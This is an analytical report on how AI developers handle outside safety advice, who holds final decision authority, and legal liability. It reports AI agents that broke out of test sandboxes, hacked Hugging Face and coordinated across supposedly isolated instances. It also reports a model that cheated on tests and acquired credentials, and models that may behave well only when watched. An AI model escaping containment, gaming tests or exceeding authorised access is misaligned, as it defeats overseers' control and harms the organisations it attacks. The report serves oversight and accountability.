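A company can fix a gap like that by rewriting a paragraph, but METR's nine recommendations in the same review would have required Anthropic to change its practices. METR wanted Anthropic to monitor close to 100 percent of its internal use of Claude Code, a programming tool, instead of 10 percent. It also suggested using several different models to check training environments for incentives to seek power. METR does not report whether Anthropic accepted any of the recommendations.

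Some criticisms came up more than once. In October 2025 METR recommended testing whether models can tell when they are being evaluated, since a model that can might behave well only during tests. This was still its main disagreement with Anthropic in March 2026. METR also asked Anthropic to restore the 2025 report's assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale. The assumption matters because a rival with weaker safeguards could give the model more chances to do harm. Anthropic's revised draft still did not include the assumption.

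The third review covered Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate scientific research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five initially gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

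METR expected Anthropic to correct this and wrote a second version of its review on that basis, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). That version still found the evidence inadequate. The most reassuring answer employees could give in the survey was a probability below 50 percent, which could mean 49 percent or zero. METR recommended adding a "below 1 percent" option, surveying more people and using more neutral wording. METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had its own test results and had seen no public reports of the model automating a key field of research. Anthropic's report dated from February, so its reliance on the survey doesn't show that Anthropic ignored METR's criticism of the same survey in March.

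| Review | Recommendations | Adopted | Declined | Reasons for declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, SecureBio and Kang on gpt-oss, August 2025 | 22 | 11 | 11 | Published for 3 |
| METR on Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | 8 | Steps towards 1 | Not reported | Not reported |
| METR on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | 9 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| METR on automated research, May 2026 | 4 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

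The Anthropic rows count only the recommendations listed at the end of each review, so they leave out the corrections to the reports themselves.

Timing also limited what these reviews could achieve. OpenAI consulted its reviewers before releasing gpt-oss, but METR reviewed Anthropic's reports after the models were in public use. Anthropic could still have changed its safeguards or withdrawn a model, but METR's advice came too late to affect the decision to release them. Outside review wasn't automatic either. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but had not done so.

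### Fixes after government testing

Less is public about advice from government testers. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI wrote that some had led to fixes. Anthropic described similar work with both agencies the same month. In one case, the testers' findings led Anthropic to restructure a safeguard instead of patching it.

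Both companies were describing their own successes. They didn't say how many recommendations they had received or list any they had declined, so readers can't calculate an adoption rate. Reports of security flaws are also the easiest kind of advice to accept, because the tester can demonstrate the problem, the fix usually takes little effort, and both sides can check whether it worked. A recommendation to postpone a release for a month has none of these advantages, and neither company described receiving one.

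### What scores for keeping promises measure

Several groups have scored developers on their safety practices. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a copy of the model. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

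A zero on this scale means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company could score zero because it protects its weights badly, or because it protects them well but avoids describing its defences to potential thieves. The study is therefore better evidence about disclosure than about security. It also can't show whether a company adopted a practice because of its pledge or would have done so anyway.

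The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects companies' own reports on how they follow the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for advanced AI. In September 2025 it summarised the first 20 submissions without scoring them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published grades for eight developers in December 2025, decided by a panel of outside experts. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, C+, and Alibaba got the lowest, D−. The panel used public material and an optional questionnaire for companies, so a developer that disclosed little could lose marks for secrecy as well as for poor practice.

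The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. But these frameworks describe what companies intend to do as their models become more capable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely has enough detail to support real assurance, and that outsiders can't tell whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

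A lapse at Anthropic shows how much such scores can miss. In May 2025 the company released its first models with special filters against help with biological and chemical weapons, and anyone grading its public documents would have given it credit for them. Anthropic later disclosed that, until April 2026, the filters did not cover the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so Anthropic's reviewers had no alerts to examine.

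Brundage and colleagues propose grading the depth of an audit on four levels. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues don't think the third or fourth level is feasible yet. A second-level audit might have caught the contractor problem if someone had compared the published safeguards with every place the models were running.

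### The test incidents of 2026

Advice on containing and monitoring models became much more urgent in 2026, when models under test broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools. From 11 to 13 July, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

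Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the agents as trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. But METR, which investigated alongside Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, concluded in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers. METR also found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

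The first three of the four break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models dated back to April, but the company did not announce them until 30 July. It attributed them to misconfigured tests that let the models reach the internet from environments that should have been sealed off. It disclosed the fourth in September.

The US government's draft guidance for frontier developers dealt mainly with misuse and theft of models, but METR had already written about models acting on their own. In October 2025 it recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and documenting incidents. In a March 2026 review, it called for wider monitoring and urged Anthropic to have people try to defeat the company's oversight procedures. METR also noted warning signs in that review. It had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 test runs, compared with five for its predecessor, although it cautioned that the comparison wasn't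 rigorous. Anthropic had also privately told METR more about the model's tendency to acquire access credentials.

The companies also received a broader warning from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed the danger of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents operate without their developer's permission, and expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

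Ignoring this advice did not clearly cause the incidents. METR wanted Anthropic to monitor employees' use of a programming tool, and that monitoring might not have covered a separate hacking test. The advice on documenting incidents is more relevant, because the first Anthropic cases went undisclosed for about three months. But METR suggested it to make future risk reports more convincing, and had no reason to think that intrusions were about to happen.

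After the incidents, both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

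OpenAI's changes did not prevent another failure. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. This second pause resembles what an airline is supposed to do with an ineffective safeguard, which is to send it back to risk assessment. Finding the next weakness before an agent does would be stronger evidence that OpenAI's system works.

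### Embedded evaluators

The incidents also led companies to promise outsiders much closer access. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training, question the staff who built it and find out whether an incident was part of a pattern. The White House Accord, which followed 17 days later, promises an external auditor but doesn't require this much access.

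Anthropic began with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that standard.

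METR is more independent of Anthropic, and it now has better access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the details of how the models are built. Anthropic has planned three tiers of access:

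| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Evaluators in the upper two tiers may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. This is a change for METR, whose two 2026 reviews Anthropic could veto. METR wrote in March that it wanted to limit the company's control to redactions, and by October Anthropic had accepted that. This is one of the few outside reviewers' recommendations whose adoption the public can confirm, though it came after months of incidents and political pressure. Days before the change, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

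In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up or engage with third parties. If he is right, evaluators could learn less from OpenAI's staff even with full access to its computers.

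On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI systems. The agreements give them some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, source code and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of partners but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

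Under terms Apollo has published, its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

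Better access won't solve every problem, because the tests are unreliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make results meaningful outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as systems grow more complex. An embedded team can at least compare test results with how a company's staff use its models, which few outsiders could do before.

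The reported terms of the agreements cover what evaluators may see and publish, but not what happens to their recommendations. They do not require Anthropic or OpenAI to answer a recommendation by a deadline or publish reasons for declining one. Apollo plans two public reports, which are unlikely to appear before spring 2027.

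## Who inside an AI company holds final responsibility?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision on most matters of severe risk, either alone or with one colleague. Both companies set this out in their safety frameworks, their published policies for handling the worst dangers of their models. If a recommendation from METR or a government tester is burdensome enough to need a decision at the top, it should therefore reach one or two identifiable people. Directors can intervene, but the frameworks seldom require anyone to ask them first.

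### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop and release models can go ahead. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. Every three to six months, the company's own experts draft a risk report on what its models can do, how well the safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Other staff criticise the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment, before the two officials decide.

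The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer approves relevant development and release decisions, reviews major contracts, monitors whether safety work gets enough resources, settles questions of interpretation and receives reports of breaches. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was already its chief science officer. Someone that senior has the authority to enforce the policy, but a chief science officer also has an interest in seeing the company's research released. To address such conflicts, the complaint rules let staff report a breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and they require that a director be among those who can receive complaints about the officer's conduct.

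After the two executives approve a risk report, they must promptly send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. The company created the Trust to protect its public mission from commercial pressure, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In April, the trustees gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewer (Anthropic, 2026, log of changes).

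A report needs approval from the board and the Trust only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to proceed. A marginal-risk argument holds that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. For example, Anthropic might justify releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon on the grounds that a rival's model offers the same help. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a major role, but in practice it would presumably be the two executives whose decision is at stake.

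Anthropic also ties the duty to inform the board to its risk reports, which it doesn't issue with each new model. If a release falls between two reports, the officer can approve it without informing the board. The trustees get regular briefings, so they would probably hear about an important release, but perhaps only afterwards.

### OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the final decision to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person he designates. That person decides whether to release a model, accepts any residual risk and provides the resources for safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviews test results, determines whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and recommends what to do next. The leader's role resembles that of aviation's accountable executive, except that the chief executive can hand it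 to someone else and OpenAI doesn't have to publish that person's name.

The advisory group has little independent power. Leadership appoints its members and its chair for limited terms, may reappoint the members, and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI wrote that the group cannot "filibuster". This arrangement prevents the group from stalling a release indefinitely, which would give it a veto without making it answer for the result. But members who want another term depend on the leadership whose plans they review.

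The board's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the chief executive and can review decisions and demand information. The full board may reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI also commits to documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary, with some limits for sensitive information. The framework does not explicitly require the chief executive to record his reasons for rejecting the group's advice.

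OpenAI came closer to that in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May to explain how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI commits to writing down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that reasoning. An investigator who obtained that written explanation could compare it with the advisory group's recommendation, but the public can't do so unless OpenAI publishes both.

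OpenAI treats marginal risk differently from Anthropic. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and publicly acknowledge the change, and it must stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are fairly demanding, but the decision follows the usual route to the chief executive, whereas Anthropic must get approval from its board and its Trust.

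### Google DeepMind and xAI

At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached one of the company's "critical capability levels". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September 2025, the company extended safety-case reviews to some large internal deployments. Its February 2025 framework named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of bodies that might approve its response to a dangerous capability. Because these were only examples, an outsider can't tell from the list which council would decide a particular case or whether anyone could overrule it.

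Elon Musk's company xAI has a less detailed structure. Its August 2025 risk management framework provided for "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks, but didn't set out who weighs their views, who approves a release or what the board does. Naming an owner for each risk is useful because it gives someone the job of reading, for instance, advice about biological weapons. But it doesn't settle what happens when that owner wants to delay a model and the rest of the company does not.

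| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Internal experts, with comments from staff and usually outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must both approve if marginal risk is a major reason to proceed | Board and Trust, after approval; the public, with redactions |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board; its safety committee can also halt a release under undertakings of October 2025 | Safety committee; employees who ask for a summary |
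| Google DeepMind (2025) | Teams that prepare the safety case | A governance body, such as one of three councils | Not specified | Governments, as an aim, if a model poses a material unmitigated risk to public safety |
| xAI (August 2025) | Risk owners | Not specified | Not specified | Law enforcement, potentially, in an emergency |

The two best-documented structures, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, both make room for outside advice. Anthropic sends any available external feedback to its two decision-makers along with the risk report, and OpenAI includes independent expert opinions, where it has asked for them, in the evidence for its advisory group. Neither company commits to answering each recommendation, so an executive at either one could read all of METR's advice, decline to follow it and still comply fully with the company's framework.

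### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI's safety committee has more power than the Preparedness Framework suggests. In October 2025 the company restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, could have challenged the change. Both agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments from OpenAI.

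Under those terms, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the for-profit company's board but can attend its meetings as an observer. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

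This is stronger than the April 2025 framework, in which the committee could review a decision but only the full board could reverse it. It also means that the chief executive can't end the discussion by showing that a model scored below the threshold. OpenAI made the promise to an outside party, so it can't quietly drop it in the next version of a policy. The committee still has no duty to approve each release. To intervene, it has to know enough about a model early enough, and most of its information comes from the executives it would be stopping.

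### Who made the decisions of 2026?

OpenAI had to use these procedures repeatedly after July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. In cybersecurity, Critical, the framework's highest level, roughly means that a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. The framework assigns such findings to the Safety Advisory Group, so the group presumably made this one, but the announcement refers only to "us".

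The finding had immediate consequences, because a Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release. A model at the next level down, "High", needs them only before release. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed changes to its safety practices and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it worked on safeguards and the new version of the framework.

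The framework does not mention training pauses by name, but it gives the chief executive or his designee "all final decisions", which would include a pause. It also lets the advisory group's chair coordinate an immediate response when a severe risk develops quickly. On paper, Sam Altman or someone he had chosen was responsible for both the August pause and the wider one after the September incident. OpenAI does not appear to have named the person who ordered either.

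Releasing Astra was a harder test, because someone had to accept a risk instead of avoiding it. On 1 September, OpenAI designated the model its first at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*, which also described stronger safeguards for its release. A limited rollout began two days later. In April 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. No new version appears to have been public at the time of the designation, so whoever accepted the residual risk probably did so under rules that OpenAI had already decided to replace. This broke no promise, since OpenAI had stated only an expectation, and the safeguards may have been stricter than the old text required. But outsiders had no up-to-date standard for judging the release.

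OpenAI then held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Press reports in late September attributed this to internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites both the pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of the company taking more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model can move from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers.

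The same account is vague about who checks these reviews. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Under the April 2025 framework, the group's job included reviewing every covered deployment. The new wording covers many more decisions, including routine ones in research, which could explain the "may". If the "may" also applies to major releases, the group's role in reviewing them is weaker than it was.

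OpenAI could have reached its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in several ways. The advisory group might have recommended a delay and Altman agreed, or the group might have been satisfied and Altman more cautious. The board committee might have used its power to halt the release, or only made clear that it would. Each possibility would support a different judgement of OpenAI's structure, and only the last two would show the board acting as a check on management. The company's internal records may well show what happened, but its public statements show only that it was willing to give up a planned release.

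### Who may change the rules?

A safety policy constrains decision-makers less than it appears to if they can also rewrite it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the usual process, so the chief executive can approve changes to the rules under which he accepts risk unless the board reverses him.

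Anthropic used its procedure to remove its best-known promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, quotes the company's earlier description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. The policy's 24 February 2026 version dropped that language.

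Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt.

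The pledge to pause had been weaker than it looked. An earlier version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards. The May 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed for a period in which a model needed stronger safeguards that were not yet ready, and Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They accept that an honest policy is better than a promise the company won't keep, but they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will weaken their own commitments without adopting the new risk reports.

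Anthropic now promises to delay model development and release only under certain conditions. If it develops a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In a closer race, it will delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, and if its own safeguards don't yet reduce risk as much as theirs. If any of those competitors can't make the argument, or Anthropic can't tell whether they can, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

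Smaller amendments can matter too. Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026, and two of them changed the threshold for automated research. In July it decided that a model would not cross the threshold if AI research was progressing at a constant or slowing rate, even if that rate was dramatically faster than people could have managed without AI. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and that a constant rate suggests other factors are holding progress back. By changing the definition, Anthropic also changes when a heavily redacted risk report must go to an outside reviewer, because the definition determines when a model counts as highly capable.

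Anthropic needs its board's approval to change its safety policy, and it publishes a list of changes. But it may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed chance to object beforehand. OpenAI's legal department is in charge of updating the Frontier Governance Framework. The company presents material changes to its safety committee and publishes the justification within 30 days of the update. Neither company makes it harder to weaken a safeguard than to strengthen one.

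### Dividing the work between teams

Companies in many industries use the three lines model to separate the people who take risks from the people who check how those risks are managed. The Institute of Internal Auditors maintains the best-known version. The people who run an activity manage its risks, specialists monitor and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. Suppose an AI developer's training team wants to give a model internet access during a test. The training team is responsible for containing the model, and a safety team under a different executive questions the plan. An internal auditor later checks whether the safety team did so, and informs the board if it did not.

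The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, includes a similar commitment. Signatories must define who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. ("Systemic risk" is the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.) They must also give those people enough authority and resources. One example of compliance in the code is an executive who monitors risk but does not run a core business such as research. A Responsible Scaling Officer who was also chief science officer would not fit that example.

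OpenAI's public response to this commitment assigns responsibility more to companies than to people. Its Frontier Governance Framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. For details of how OpenAI decides on releases, the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which gives that decision to the chief executive or his designee. A European regulator would know which company to contact but not which executive is responsible for the risk that a model will help hackers.

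The four layers of the White House Accord correspond roughly to the same functions:

| Function | Three lines model | EU code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the activity and control its risks | First line | Risk ownership | Internal controls, with no named owner |
| Monitor and challenge | Second line | Support and monitoring | Internal team |
| Check independently | Third line, internal audit | Internal and, where appropriate, external assurance | External auditor or evaluator |
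| Oversee | Board | Risk oversight | Committee of independent directors |

The Accord is stricter about external auditing, since every signatory promises to hire an external auditor, while the EU code leaves more room for internal assurance. But the Accord's bottom layer is a set of controls, whereas the EU code covers who owns the risk. A company could form the team, hire the auditor and convene the committee by the January deadline without settling who may approve a dangerous release. The auditor could then find a fault and have no obvious person to report it to.

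Britain's banks had all the recommended layers before the 2008 financial crisis, but these did not protect them. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines approach had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Banks had blurred responsibilities, and their risk and compliance officers lacked the standing to challenge the people making money. The commission also found that top bankers avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It recommended making individuals answerable for particular parts of a bank.

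### One named person, or several with a veto?

Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start work. The bank gives the regulator a statement of each manager's responsibilities and a map showing how they fit together, so that none is left unassigned. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager, but it must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

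Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB when the bank moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018 and many of them could not get into their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB got enough assurance that its supplier was ready. An AI executive who approved a release based on a contractor's test results, without asking how the contractor had done the tests, would be in a similar position.

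Supporters of a single responsible executive can point to OpenAI's 2026 announcements, in which the company attributes every decision to "we". If one executive had to sign each decision to accept a risk, that person would have a strong reason to read the advisory group's objections and ask for more evidence. Investigators would know whom to question. Outside advice would also be harder to overlook, since the same executive would have to explain why the company had declined it.

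The chief executive is usually the only plausible person to hold final responsibility at an AI company, but may also have the most to gain from a release. OpenAI's chief executive already holds this responsibility, and the company's framework lets him delegate it. In banking, a regulator can refuse to approve managers and can end their careers, though fines on individuals have been uncommon. No public body licenses AI executives, so a developer could copy the banking regime's paperwork and still leave the final decision with someone who faces no penalty for making it badly.

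Others would make the board share the decision. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require its directors to sign off before deploying a model above a certain capability level, which they consider a relatively easy way to increase accountability. Directors who don't run the company are less likely to have promised customers a launch date, and OpenAI's committee members must consider its legal mission ahead of profit. Anthropic has already accepted the principle for releases that depend heavily on marginal risk.

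When approval is shared, individuals can hide behind the collective decision, as bankers did. Directors also meet rarely, know less than the staff and depend on management for evidence. Their formal powers may fail when they try to use them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the company's employees had threatened to leave and most of the directors had agreed to step down. Blocking one release is a smaller step, so staff and investors might tolerate it more easily. But an OpenAI director considering a veto would surely remember how that dismissal ended.

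Whether the board or a named executive should hold final responsibility probably depends on the decision. METR alone made nine recommendations in one review of Anthropic, and no board could sensibly rule on each request for wider monitoring or a better survey. A named executive can rule on these requests and give reasons. The decision to release an open-weight model is better suited to the board, because nobody can recall the model and a company makes few such decisions in a year. The delay of asking the board first is then a small drawback, provided that the executive still signs the recommendation and the company records how each director voted.

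## When can a company or its directors be held to guidance that was not binding?

A company that declines non-binding advice breaks no rule, but it may have to defend the choice in court if someone is harmed. Plaintiffs can use the advice as evidence of what a careful company would have done, or of what the directors knew. Regulators can also sue over what the company told the public about its safety, and some legislatures now require developers to keep the promises in their safety frameworks.

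### Negligence

Someone who sues a company for negligence must prove that it owed them a duty of care, that it took less than reasonable care, and that this caused their loss. Non-binding guidance is mainly relevant to whether the company took reasonable care. Departing from the guidance isn't automatically a breach, but the claimant can use the guidance to show that the company should have known of the danger and that a precaution was available.

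A company can't always defend itself by showing that its competitors ignored the same advice. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the forecasts that sent other tugs into shelter. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that a court found the tugs at fault in 1932, even though sailing without a receiver was common practice, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a safety device, and that courts must ultimately decide what reasonable care requires.

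In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand put the reasoning into a formula. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a government tester advises a developer to cut a hacking test off from the internet, at a cost of $2 million. The developer declines, and its model does $100 million of damage to a hospital's computers. If isolating the test would have reduced the chance of this from 5 percent to 1 percent, the precaution was worth 0.04 × $100 million = $4 million, and the developer should have paid for it. If it would have reduced the chance only from 2 percent to 1 percent, the precaution was worth $1 million and the developer acted reasonably. The two sides would therefore argue mostly about the percentages, and the tester's written advice would be good evidence of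 what the developer had reason to believe at the time.

Kierans and colleagues describe voluntary AI standards more accurately when they write of "potential legal weight" than when they argue that the standards "already carry legal force" for this reason. The second claim is too strong because the tugboat case shows only that common practice doesn't set the limit of reasonable care. It doesn't establish how much weight a jury should give a NIST framework. Much AI guidance is also too general to show that a company should have taken a particular precaution.

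A claimant who proves carelessness can still lose. The hospital would have to show that isolating the test would have stopped the intrusion. The developer could dispute this if its model had found another way out. Many American courts also refuse damages for purely financial losses when the parties are strangers. If a criminal used the model, the developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. His opinion doesn't bind a court hearing a private claim.

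### Guidance in a British manslaughter trial

In Britain, safety guidance can help convict a company of a crime. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company commits an offence if the way it organises its activities causes a death through a gross breach of a duty of care. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the failure, and the company's conduct must have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected.

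Under section 8, jurors deciding whether the breach was gross must consider whether the company broke health and safety law, how serious the failure was and how great a risk of death it created. They may also consider, but do not have to, any relevant health and safety guidance and whether attitudes or accepted practices inside the company encouraged the failure.

The first company convicted under the act was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, which was fined £385,000 in 2011. A young geologist had died when the sides of a trial pit collapsed on him. Prosecutors argued that the company had ignored well-known industry guidance against entering unsupported pits more than 1.2 metres deep. Because the guidance gave an exact depth, the departure from it was easy to prove. Advice to an AI developer to "consider further testing" would be much less useful to a prosecutor.

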